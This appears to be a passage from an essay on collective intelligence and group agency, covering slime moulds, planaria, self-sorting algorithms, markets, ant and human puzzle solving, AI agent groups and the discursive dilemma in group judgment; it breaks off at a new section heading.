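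However, the mould's tendency to avoid slime is inherited. Forest floors are full of dead ends, and a mould that kept searching the same one would starve. Past selection could therefore have produced the rule that lets the mould escape the trap, even though none of its ancestors met a plastic barrier. The experiment is much stronger evidence against guidance by a food gradient than against guidance by past selection.

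### Flatworms in barium chloride

Researchers can test a system on a problem that selection is less likely to have prepared it for by exposing it to a chemical that its ancestors almost certainly never lived in. Barium chloride, for example, blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. When the flatworm *Dugesia japonica* is put in a barium chloride solution, its head degenerates, but it then grows a new head that tolerates the barium. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a model for studying acquired tolerance. They found that the activity of relatively few genes had changed, but they had pooled worms together, so they could not tell whether different worms had found different solutions.

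Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, measured gene activity in individual planarian worms. They kept 50 worms in barium chloride and 35 in spring water, each worm alone. After 23 days they compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six undamaged worms from the spring water. To separate the effects of barium from those of regrowth, they also tested six worms that had regrown from tail pieces in spring water. Out of nearly 40,000 genes, 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the undamaged worms, and 1,853 differed between the worms regrown from tails and the undamaged worms.

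The response to barium was therefore fairly specific. It included increased activity in several genes that affect the movement of ions across cell membranes, which barium disrupts. Kapsetaki and colleagues describe finding such a response as a difficult search problem, because a worm could change its gene activity in an immense number of ways, most of which would not help.

The experimenters gave the worms no clue about how to tolerate barium. The worms also did not seem to need one another's help. In a further experiment, worms that recovered alone had almost the same gene activity as worms that recovered in groups of 30, although Kapsetaki and colleagues measured only three of the lone worms. Tolerance could not have spread simply because worms with better genes survived, since the worms were clones. Some worms died, and the researchers measured only those that fully recovered, but most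 worms in barium in the main experiment lost their heads and regrew them.

Selection might still have taken place within each worm. If its cells respond to barium in slightly different ways, and those that happen to tolerate it survive to build the new head, the worm could adapt by trial and error. This would make the result less mysterious, but the selection would not be outside guidance, because it would happen inside the worm.

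Natural selection may still have produced the worms' response to barium. Even if their ancestors never encountered barium, they must have encountered other things that upset the balance of ions in their cells. A general response to such upsets could explain why Kapsetaki and colleagues found one robust pattern of gene activity, with at most one variant, rather than a different solution in each worm. Researchers could help test this by exposing worms to several unfamiliar chemicals that disturb the balance in different ways. If the worms adjusted their response to suit each chemical, a single inherited routine would be less plausible.

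In *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, Watson and Levin (2023) describe how about eight cells normally join to form the wall of a kidney tubule in newts. If experimenters make the cells much larger, fewer of them form a tubule of the same diameter. If the cells are larger still, a single cell uses a different mechanism, bending around itself to form a tubule of that same diameter. Watson and Levin consider this intelligence in William James's sense of reaching the same end by different means. They hold that intelligence belongs to a collective when it comes from the relations between the members rather than from their individual cleverness.

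*Biological agency*, a sceptical review of this kind of research, argues that it is theoretically unsound to credit organisms with an agency that natural selection and bodily mechanisms cannot explain. On this view, the newt's flexible way of building tubules evolved like its other traits, and calling the newt an agent does not explain it.

Watson argues that past selection does not determine how an organism will respond to new circumstances, just as training does not determine how a neural network will respond to new inputs. For example, two small networks can learn to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. Both can give the right answer for all four training examples, which are the combinations of on and off, but have different internal arrangements. When the inputs take intermediate values, the networks give different answers in about half of the possible cases. Watson argues that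 an organism's response to new circumstances depends on the history of the whole organism.

This shows that selection need not have supplied a particular answer. But the organism may have reached a good answer by luck, because whenever the two networks disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. An organism relying on luck would eventually fail in a series of varied problems, which is another reason to test the worms on more than one chemical.

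### Numbers that sort themselves

An organism may always contain a mechanism that nobody has discovered. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, avoided this difficulty by studying short computer programs that put numbers in order. Usually one program inspects the list and moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead had each number move itself according to the numbers at certain other places in the list. They call the numbers cells because they use them to model how cells arrange themselves in an embryo.

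They adapted three standard sorting methods. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger. In insertion sort, it swaps only to the left, and only once the numbers on that side are in order. In selection sort, each number has a target position, which is at first the far left. If the number there is smaller, the target moves one place to the right. Otherwise, the two numbers swap.

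Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, with lists of 100 numbers in the efficiency tests, and then broke some of the numbers. Some broken numbers could not start a swap but could still be moved by their neighbours, while others could not move at all. Under both kinds of damage, the self-moving versions ended with fewer errors than the centrally controlled versions. With three broken but movable numbers, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 numbers out of order and selection sort left 13.24. With three immovable numbers, bubble sort's average rose to 5.37 and selection sort's fell to 2.91.

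Zhang and colleagues also claim that the lists show delayed gratification. They measure it using "sortedness", the percentage of numbers that are in the right order relative to their left neighbour. When sortedness falls and then rises, they subtract the fall from the rise and divide the result by the fall. In self-moving bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. In insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when there are obstacles, as James's Romeo would, rather than moving at random.

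A short example casts doubt on this. Suppose bubble sort starts with the list 2, 4, 1, 3, with no broken numbers and one swap at a time. The last column counts every pair in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't neighbours.

| List | Next swap | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 4 and 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 2 and 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 4 and 3 | 75% | 1 |
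| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | 100% | 0 |

In the first step, the 4 moves right and the 1 moves left, both toward their final positions. Yet sortedness falls from 75 to 50 per cent, because the 1 now comes right after the 2, and the 4 right before the 3. Sortedness then rises by 50 points, so the delayed gratification score is (50 − 25)/25, or 1, even though there was no obstacle to get around.

If one instead counts the pairs that are in the wrong order, the list gets steadily closer to being sorted. Each swap in any bubble sort exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged, so the count falls by exactly one, however many numbers are broken. The apparent backtracking therefore comes from the choice of measure, whereas a slime mould leaving a trap moves physically further from the food.

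Bubble sort cannot get around an immovable number, because numbers swap only with their neighbours and so none can cross from one side of it to the other. Selection sort can, because its numbers swap over longer distances. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a 3 that cannot enter the third position takes the fourth instead, and the list recovers later. This looks more like a detour, but selection sort is the method whose score did not clearly increase with the number of obstacles.

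The centrally controlled versions also showed delayed gratification, and in bubble and insertion sort their scores rose as more numbers were broken. So whatever the score measures does not require distributed control.

Any hidden guidance is most likely to be in the programmer's rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that their rules contain no instructions for dealing with broken numbers, and no step that checks whether the list is getting more orderly. In that respect, the broken numbers are a new problem. But a list is sorted when no number is larger than its right neighbour, and the bubble sort rule makes each number correct any violation of that condition. The programmer has therefore supplied nearly all of the solution, except for the ability to tolerate some damage.

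Zhang and colleagues also report behaviour that the programmer did not ask for. When they mixed numbers sorted by different methods, those with the same method tended to cluster during the sort, although no number's program could detect which method another was using. In a mixture of bubble and selection sort, the proportion of neighbours with the same method reached 0.72. In a control that gave two labels to a single method, the proportion of neighbours with the same label reached 0.65. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a difference in speed may cause the clustering, since numbers sorted by selection sort reach their places in fewer swaps. They also describe the clustering as an emergent goal.

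Clustering was unexpected, but nobody had identified it as a goal before seeing it happen. To show that the list was pursuing it, one would have to break up the clusters halfway through and see whether they re-formed, preferably by a different route. A stable result is not enough, because a list can settle in a state that it would be strange to call its goal. When Zhang and colleagues made one method sort upwards and the other downwards, the lists settled partly sorted, at about 74 per cent in one combination and 38 per cent in another.

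### Hayek's tin shortage

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described a much larger distributed system solving a problem. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a valuable new use for it. Most users of tin do not know which has happened, and they do not need to. The price goes up, so they use less. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, so their users start to economise too.

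A cannery might switch to glass jars if tin costs more than $30 a kilogram, while an electronics firm might be willing to pay $90 because it needs only a little tin for each circuit board. If the price rose from $25 to $35, the cannery would switch and the electronics firm would keep using tin. The firm that can give up tin at the lower cost would do so, even though neither firm has heard of the other and no official has compared their needs.

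The market does well on two of the three conditions. This particular shortage may never have happened before, and nobody who knew the best way to share out the remaining tin told the firms what to do. Although legislators designed the property and contract laws that the market relies on, those laws don't specify who should give up tin, so they are more like the general abilities that selection gives an organism.

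The remaining condition is that the system was already pursuing the goal by which we judge its success. Here the cannery wanted to sell fruit, and the electronics firm wanted to sell circuit boards. Hayek denied that the market has goals of its own. He later distinguished organisations, which people set up for particular purposes, from spontaneous orders such as the market, which let people pursue different purposes without agreeing on common ones. The rise in price solved the problem by the standards of the firms and their customers, and the market had no standard of its own.

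Watson's account would not necessarily make the market an agent either, even though the account judges a system by the goals of its parts and the price of tin helps to resolve a conflict between those goals. Each firm takes the best option available to it at the current price. Unlike the four friends when they changed apps, the firms do not have to go through a period in which they are all worse off to reach something better. If they did get through such a period because of relations they had built up by trading, Watson would have more reason to see agency in the market as a whole, but Hayek could still deny that the market had any purpose beyond the firms' own.

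The tin example shows that a system can solve new problems without guidance and still have no goals of its own. Its success may be good evidence of collective intelligence, but showing that it is an agent also requires finding a goal that belongs to the whole. A wartime tin board charged with keeping the army supplied with canned food, for instance, would try rationing or collect scrap if high prices failed to free enough tin. But if a cheap new material made tin worthless, traders would stop dealing in it, and nothing in the market would act to bring the tin trade back.

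## Whether the ability belongs to the group or to its members

No single firm worked out how to share the remaining tin, but in many groups one member could have solved the problem alone. A team of five may win a quiz because one member answers every question. Before crediting a group with an ability, an observer needs to know what its members would have achieved on their own.

### Three baselines

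The easiest test for a group to pass is to outscore its average member. Suppose a quiz team consists of a teacher who can answer 80 per cent of the questions and four friends who can answer none. The average member scores 16 per cent. If the team writes down whatever the teacher says, it scores 80 per cent, five times the average, although her friends have contributed nothing.

Comparing the team with its best member avoids this mistake, because the team has to score more than 80 per cent. The observer should choose the best member in advance, using other questions. Even among equally good players, someone will get the highest score on the night by luck, and requiring the team to beat that score would be too strict.

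A team can beat its best member even if the members do nothing together, though. Suppose five people each have a probability of 0.3 of opening a puzzle box. The probability that all five fail is 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.17, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.83

This would be true even if the five had never met and each had a box in a separate room. A team that worked together and opened the box 75 per cent of the time would do far better than any of its members alone, but worse than five people working separately. A fair test therefore also compares the group with the same number of individuals who work apart and pool their answers.

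The calculation assumes that the five succeed or fail independently, and that everyone can recognise a correct answer, as when a box opens. If they had to decide by majority vote instead, at least three would have to be right, which has a probability of only 0.16. Voting helps when the members are usually right. If each had a probability of 0.7 of being right, the majority would be right with probability 0.84, as Condorcet's jury theorem describes. According to *Collective route memories emerge through differential forgetting of navigational information*, a study of homing pigeons, researchers usually explain the better decisions of larger animal groups by this kind of pooling.

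*Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* describes an experiment that used the pooled baseline. The researchers gave these small monkeys problems to solve, either alone or in groups, and combined the scores of the lone animals into "virtual groups". Marmosets in real groups were more likely to solve the problems and solved them faster. Pooling cannot explain the difference, but each monkey trying harder in company may explain it. The marmosets in real groups persevered more, especially after one of them had solved a complex task.

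Researchers often struggle to find a task that both an individual and a group can attempt. For example, they can't give a neuron and a brain the same test. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends puzzles that can be built at any size, and mentions longhorn crazy ants as suitable subjects because they carry small loads home alone and large ones in teams.

### Ants, people and a T-shaped load

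Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes. Both had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after a particular series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing its long end into the first slit, is wrong.

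The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports that ants worked alone, in groups of about seven, or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine, or in groups of 26. The people had volunteered, while the ants mistook the load for food and tried to take it to their nest.

Because ants cannot discuss a plan, the researchers told some of the human groups not to speak or gesture. Members of these groups wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their mouths and eyes, and they could hold the load only by handles that measured how hard each person pulled. Other groups could talk freely.

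The ants did better in larger groups. Giancotti reports in *My Notes on*, a blog post summarising the paper, that very few lone ants ever solved the puzzle, while small groups solved it about half the time and large groups always solved it eventually. People working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for groups that could not communicate and 75 per cent for groups that could.

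These figures are approximate, so they allow only a rough comparison with the baselines. If one person succeeds 60 per cent of the time, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one of two people working on separate copies of the puzzle will succeed. The talking groups had at least six members and did worse than that. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they did as well as their average member but worse than their best.

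The groups of ants clearly did better than the average ant, but pooling could account for some of their success. If one lone ant in fifty could solve the puzzle, for example, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least one of 80 ants working apart would solve it. With seven ants, the chance would be only 13 per cent, so pooling would explain much less of the small groups' success.

How the ants move the load is better evidence that the ability belongs to the group. Dreyer and colleagues built a simulation in which an ant that grabs the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then tends to pull whichever way the load is moving. When many ants are pulling, a newcomer can hardly change the load's direction, so the load moves smoothly, and when it hits a wall it slides along it until it reaches an opening. The simulated ants performed much like the real ones, although no simulated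 ant had information about the shape of the load or the chambers.

Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that the group has and single ants lack. It works much like the momentum that can carry Watson's rolling ball over a small rise. But Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, also partly credits single ants when the group carries loads over natural ground. In CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, he explains that collective motion helps the ants roll a load over rocks but would leave them stuck in dead ends. Individual ants that know the way get the group out.

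Readings from the handles showed that, in groups that could not communicate, the people who pulled first set the direction, in effect by majority vote, and everyone else quickly joined in. As a result, these groups tended to try the obvious moves. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who cannot debate will back the option they expect others to choose, even if they have a better idea themselves. Groups that could talk often discussed the problem for tens of seconds before moving anything, but discussion did little to help them recognise and follow their most competent member.

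Even among ants, groups do not always choose better than individuals. In simulations reported by Yirka (2013), colonies chose better than single ants when two nests were similar, but worse when one was clearly superior.

### A general factor of group performance

Testing whether a group is good at solving problems in general takes more than one kind of task. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported that human groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others too. Psychologists had long seen the same pattern in individuals, and they attribute it to a general factor of intelligence. Woolley and colleagues proposed a similar factor for groups, which researchers now call the c-factor.

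Researchers measure a group's ability by giving it a varied set of tasks and finding the single score that best summarises its results on all of them. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* describes one such set of tasks, completed online by 68 groups of four people. The groups thought of uses for a brick, solved visual pattern puzzles, tried to remember details of videos, and copied passages of text into a shared document. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, a replication of Woolley's study with new tasks, the single score accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in results among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that worked online.

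A general factor in groups' scores does not establish that the ability belongs to the groups. If every group sent its cleverest member to do all the tasks alone, some groups would still do well on most tasks and others badly. Researchers would find a general factor, but it would be the intelligence of the individuals who took the tests. They therefore have to control for the members' own abilities.

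Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the c-factor and performance on other group tasks, so the factor accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance. Only four of the studies, covering 366 groups, had controlled for members' intelligence. *High-performing teams* cites an earlier analysis in which members' average intelligence correlated at 0.31 with group performance. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but they give little reason to think that the c-factor predicts more than members' intelligence does.

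Researchers also disagree about what causes the factor and whether it exists. Woolley and colleagues linked it to members taking equal turns in conversation, their skill at reading other people's feelings, and the proportion of women in the group. *High-performing teams* reports no significant relationship with any of these, though groups with more conscientious members tended to do better. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued that a general factor explains too little of how groups perform on most tasks. A 2021 meta-analysis led by Christoph Riedl found evidence for the factor and found that it depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

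If Riedl's team is right, groups differ in a general ability that one cannot infer from their members' skills. A group with a high score could still do worse than its best member working alone, because the score only compares groups with other groups.

### Synergy

Other research looks at how information is spread across the members. Synergy is information that the parts of a system carry together but that no part carries alone. Staircase lamps often have one switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, you learn nothing about the lamp from seeing one switch, but you can work out whether it is on from seeing both. Two thermometers in the same room are redundant instead, because they give the same information.

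One can divide the information that two parts give about something into four amounts:

total = unique to part 1 + unique to part 2 + redundant + synergistic

The staircase switches together provide one bit of information, enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. All of it is synergistic, so the other three amounts are zero.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents are in the group.

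Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses have to add up to 247. If they all guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If they all respond by guessing 24, the total drops to 240, which is too low, and they may alternate between the two indefinitely. They can succeed if seven guess 25 and three guess 24, but nobody tells them which agents should go lower.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first just explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values. The third included personas too, and told agents to think about what the others might do and how their own actions might affect the group.

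One of Riedl's tests for synergy compares the whole group with its members taken one at a time. Let V be the group's error, meaning the difference between its total and the target, and let X<sub>k</sub> be agent k's guess, measured from an equal share of the target. The score is:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(X<sub>k</sub> now; V next)

Here I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses can account for. S can be negative even when there is synergy, because the formula subtracts redundant information once for every agent that carries it. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents.

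In short games, chance patterns can easily look like synergy. To control for this, Riedl compared the real games with shuffled versions. Some shuffles mixed up which agent made which guess, breaking any link between an agent and a role. Others shifted each agent's guesses in time, so each agent kept its own pattern but no longer lined up with the rest.

Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed the first test individually at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. But when Riedl combined the results, the evidence for synergy was strong with all three prompts and remained after corrections for bias. The findings are therefore stronger evidence about the hundreds of groups taken together than about any particular group.

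The prompts changed how the agents coordinated. With personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than the others. One agent explained its choice of number by citing its experience herding cattle. The instruction to think about others differentiated the agents further. With this instruction, but not with the other prompts, the guesses of three agents taken together helped predict the group's next error. However, three agents predicted the error hardly better than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the new stability mainly to agents aligning with the group's total.

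The prompts did not significantly change how often the groups succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both tended to do better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets redundancy here as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary roles. This fits the guessing game, in which ten agents that all move in the right direction can still overshoot unless some move less than others.

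Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, but the smallest, Llama 8B, largely failed to stop oscillating.

Riedl did not try to show that a team does better than a single agent, and in this game it probably would not. If the target lay between 0 and 500, one agent choosing the total could halve the range with each guess and find the target in at most nine. The agents need complementary roles only because the game divides the total among them. Synergy also does not require intelligence, as the staircase switches show.

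### Testing a society of AI agents

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence in a much larger group that nobody had organised to perform a task. They studied MoltBook, a social media platform where more than two million AI agents write posts and comment on one another's. The researchers added "probing agents", which looked like ordinary users but posted tasks with known answers, and left the other agents to respond as they liked. To count as collectively intelligent, the society had to do better than its best member could alone.

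The hardest task used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the language models that commonly run the agents, answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of them correctly on their own. On MoltBook, only four of the questions (0.19 per cent) received a comment containing the right answer, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments.

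On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussion as a whole reached the right answer three times, GPT-5.2 five times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven times. The models still did better, but the comparison now depends on only a few answers. A judging program rated 76.5 per cent of the comments superficial or irrelevant.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions contained useful reasoning. They removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models before asking them the same questions. Three models did better than they had without the comments, five did worse and one did the same.

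For an easier task, the researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and spread the necessary facts over several comments. One post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while one comment said that she played 40 games a year and another that she scored 21 points a game. Ninety-three of the problems received no replies from ordinary agents. The other ten received 17 comments, 12 of which attempted an answer, 11 of them correctly. The agents could evidently combine facts from several comments when they tried, although one agent could have done each calculation alone.

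The simplest task was to continue a count, for example by replying "8" to "7". Thirty-five of the 50 counting posts received no reply. The other 15 received 17 replies, six of which continued the sequence correctly.

Li and colleagues examined posts across the platform and found that discussions rarely went beyond a single round of replies, so the silence was not just a reaction to the probing agents' posts. They conclude that a large population does not produce collective intelligence by itself, and that the main obstacle is a lack of interaction.

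The low scores are evidence of what the agents do on MoltBook when left alone, but little evidence of what they could do if they had a reason to cooperate. An agent that ignores a stranger's exam question may still be able to answer it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that failing to detect a capacity does not establish that it is absent.

A better score would not necessarily have shown collective intelligence either. If thousands of agents had answered each question separately, their answers might have included the right one on more questions than the best single model got right. Pooling the answers would then have been enough to beat the best member. Settling on the right answer through discussion would have met a higher standard, because the agents would also have had to recognise which answer was right.

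### Ability without a goal

Suppose a group of 26 people moved the T-shaped load better than its best member could, and better than 26 people working separately. The group would have an ability that pooling could not explain, but like the tin market, it could have that ability without a goal of its own. Its members moved the load because the researchers had asked them to, and they would leave once it was through the second slit. If somebody later pushed the load back, nothing in the group would make them return to move it out again.

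## Whether a group's judgments and choices are consistent

Suppose the 26 people who moved the load formed a club for solving such puzzles. The club would have a goal, at least formally, but to pursue it, the club would also need consistent views about what to do. If it decided both that the long end should go into the slit first and that the short end should, some members would push while others pulled, and the load would stay where it was.

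The main reason to think that an agent must be fairly consistent is that a goal leads to action only through beliefs about how to reach it, and contradictory beliefs support contradictory actions. Contradictory beliefs also prevent an observer from applying the intentional stance, since no action would be rational given all of them.

Inconsistent preferences cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the club has three members and owns a raft. The first member prefers a canoe, then a dinghy, then a raft. The second prefers a dinghy, then a raft, then a canoe, and the third prefers a raft, then a canoe, then a dinghy. The first and second members would vote to pay £20 to swap the raft for a dinghy, the first and third to pay £20 to swap the dinghy for a canoe, and the second and third to pay £20 to swap the canoe for a raft. After three votes the club has its old raft back and is £60 poorer,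 although each member's own ranking is consistent.

### The discursive dilemma

Judgments can go wrong in a similar way. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), and not otherwise. The judges think as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
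|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A court that votes on each question can find that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable, even though no judge has made a mistake in reasoning. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem a discursive dilemma. A group must either follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

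In another of their examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they could bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions, so a majority of two to one accepts each condition, but nobody is in favour of giving up the money.

Such cases need not be rare. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on p and q, six of the 64 possible courts, or about 9 per cent, face the dilemma. In a very large group the figure approaches 25 per cent, because p and q each have an even chance of winning a majority, while only about a quarter of the members accept both. Real opinions are not random, and people who discuss the question beforehand may end up with views that fit together better.

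### The impossibility theorem

Procedures other than majority voting can also produce inconsistent group judgments. List and Pettit considered every procedure for turning members' judgments on connected propositions, including p, q and "p and q", into group judgments. They assumed that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and required the same of the group's judgments. For each proposition, a complete set of judgments includes either the proposition or its negation, and a consistent set never includes both. A deductively closed set includes every proposition under consideration that follows from the others in the set.

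They then imposed three conditions on the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for any combination of views that rational members could hold. Anonymity means that it must not matter who holds which view, so the result would stay the same if two members swapped all their opinions. Systematicity means that the group's judgment on a proposition must depend only on what the members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If six votes out of ten are enough to accept p, they must also be enough to accept q.

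List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all three conditions and always give the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

The court example shows why for three members. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept that "p and q" is false, so under anonymity and systematicity the court has to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to say that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there was both a contract and a breach, which is also a contradiction.

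So a group has to give something up to be reliably consistent, and what it gives up affects whose attitudes it ends up with. It could abandon anonymity and let one person decide everything. Its judgments would then be as consistent as hers, but they would be hers, so the observer would be detecting the agency of the person in control, as with the marionette.

The group could also rely on its members' views lining up. Suppose the members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match hers and the group is consistent because she is. An observer who saw only the group's judgments could not tell whether they were evidence about the group or about the person in the middle.

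Another option is to require more than a bare majority and give up on completeness. With three propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions. Fewer than a third of the members then dissent from each of the group's judgments, so even if the dissenters are all different people, at least one member agrees with everything the group accepts. Since her judgments are consistent, the group's must be too. But the group will often have no view. In the court example, none of the propositions has more than two-thirds support, so the judges couldn't rule.

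Giving up systematicity is usually more practical. The judges could vote only on the premises, p and q, and derive the verdict from the results. They would find the defendant liable, although two of the three think he is not. List and Pettit point out that this works only if the members can agree on which propositions are the premises, and some members may treat as a conclusion what others treat as a premise.

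### The straw vote

Pettit also describes a more flexible way to give up systematicity, called the straw-vote procedure. Members vote on each question as it comes up but treat the result as provisional until they have checked it against what the group already accepts. If there is a conflict, they review all the judgments involved and decide which to drop.

List and Pettit mention a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has ruled out borrowing and has three factions of equal size, which disagree in the same pattern as the judges. One faction supports all three measures. Another wants only the tax cut, and the third wants only the extra defence spending, so neither sees a need for other cuts. The September straw vote goes against the cuts, which leaves the party with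 inconsistent policies. It can resolve this by accepting the spending cuts, abandoning the tax cut or abandoning the extra defence spending, but two-thirds of its members oppose each option.

List and Pettit take this as strong evidence that the attitudes are the group's own. The party may come to oppose a tax cut that most of its members want, whereas on Quinton's view, saying that a party opposes a tax cut means that all or most of its members do. Polling the members about taxes would not reveal the party's position either, since another party whose members held the same opinions might have dropped the defence spending instead. Pettit (2001), in *Groups with Minds of their Own*, calls such a group's mentality "starkly discontinuous" with that of its members.

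The argument is effective against Quinton, but it is less clear that it establishes anything as strong as a separate mind. When the court derives its verdict from the votes on p and q, the verdict still depends entirely on the judges' opinions, though not on their opinions about the verdict, and a simple formula is enough to calculate it. The straw vote is harder to reduce to a formula, but it is the members who notice the conflict and decide what to do about it.

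Members may also vote tactically. Suppose Judge B thinks there was a valid contract but no breach, and knows that the court will derive its verdict from the votes on p and q. He can get the verdict he believes in by voting against p. The court will then hold that there was no contract and that the defendant is not liable, which is consistent. But an observer who explained the verdict by the court's belief that there was no contract would miss the tactical vote, because two of the three judges believe there was a contract.

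This is a serious objection for a small group whose members know one another's opinions. It is weaker for a party with thousands of members, few of whom could tell when a false vote would help them. False votes can also backfire when a group has to stand by its earlier judgments. If the next case depends on the same contract, Judge B may regret helping the court declare it invalid.

### Ant colonies and decoy nests

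Researchers look for consistency in ants' choices, since ants do not vote on propositions. A consistent chooser's preference between two options should not depend on whether an inferior third option is available. People often fail this test. For example, a customer who is undecided between a small, cheap coffee machine and a large, expensive one may buy the large one after seeing a second large machine that costs even more and is no better. The comparison makes the first large machine look like a bargain.

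Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tested whether adding a decoy would change how ant colonies choose between two nests. They used *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, a species that lives in cavities as small as an acorn. According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, the researchers first offered 26 colonies a choice of two nests, A and B, and the colonies split roughly equally between them. Then they added a decoy, such as a nest similar to B but with an even brighter interior, which the ants like less. The decoys had no effect, although one resembling B should have made B more attractive by comparison.

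In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave both colonies and lone ants a difficult choice of nests. The lone ants switched their preference between two nests after they had experienced an unattractive decoy, but the colonies did not.

The colonies may do better because most ants in a colony know of only one option, as Pratt told Scientist Live. The decoy cannot make nest B look better to an ant that has visited only B. *Temnothorax* ants can compare nests, but according to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a model in which they never do so reproduces the colonies' choices. Each simulated ant either accepts a nest and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching.

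Researchers have found the same contrast in other tests. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* notes, in summing up earlier work, that lone ants are prone to choice overload, choosing badly when there are many nests to visit, but colonies are not. When two nests are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm, so a rational chooser should decide quickly. *Data from: Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* describes an experiment in which lone ants took longer to decide when the nests were similar, as people do, but colonies did not.

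These results are good evidence that a colony's consistent preferences are its own, because an observer could not have predicted them from its ants' preferences. But not all distributed systems are this consistent. Slime moulds also compare options, and their choices can be irrational in the same sense as those of lone ants.

Even recruitment does not guarantee that a colony will choose consistently. It works by positive feedback, since each ant that accepts a nest brings others who may recruit in turn. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) calculated that the strength of feedback that gives a group the best chance of choosing the best option depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback is right for two options may therefore change its preference when a third is added. They conclude that any group that relies on positive feedback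 will look irrational under some experimental conditions, so the colonies that ignored the decoys might fail a different test.

### Couples and shoppers

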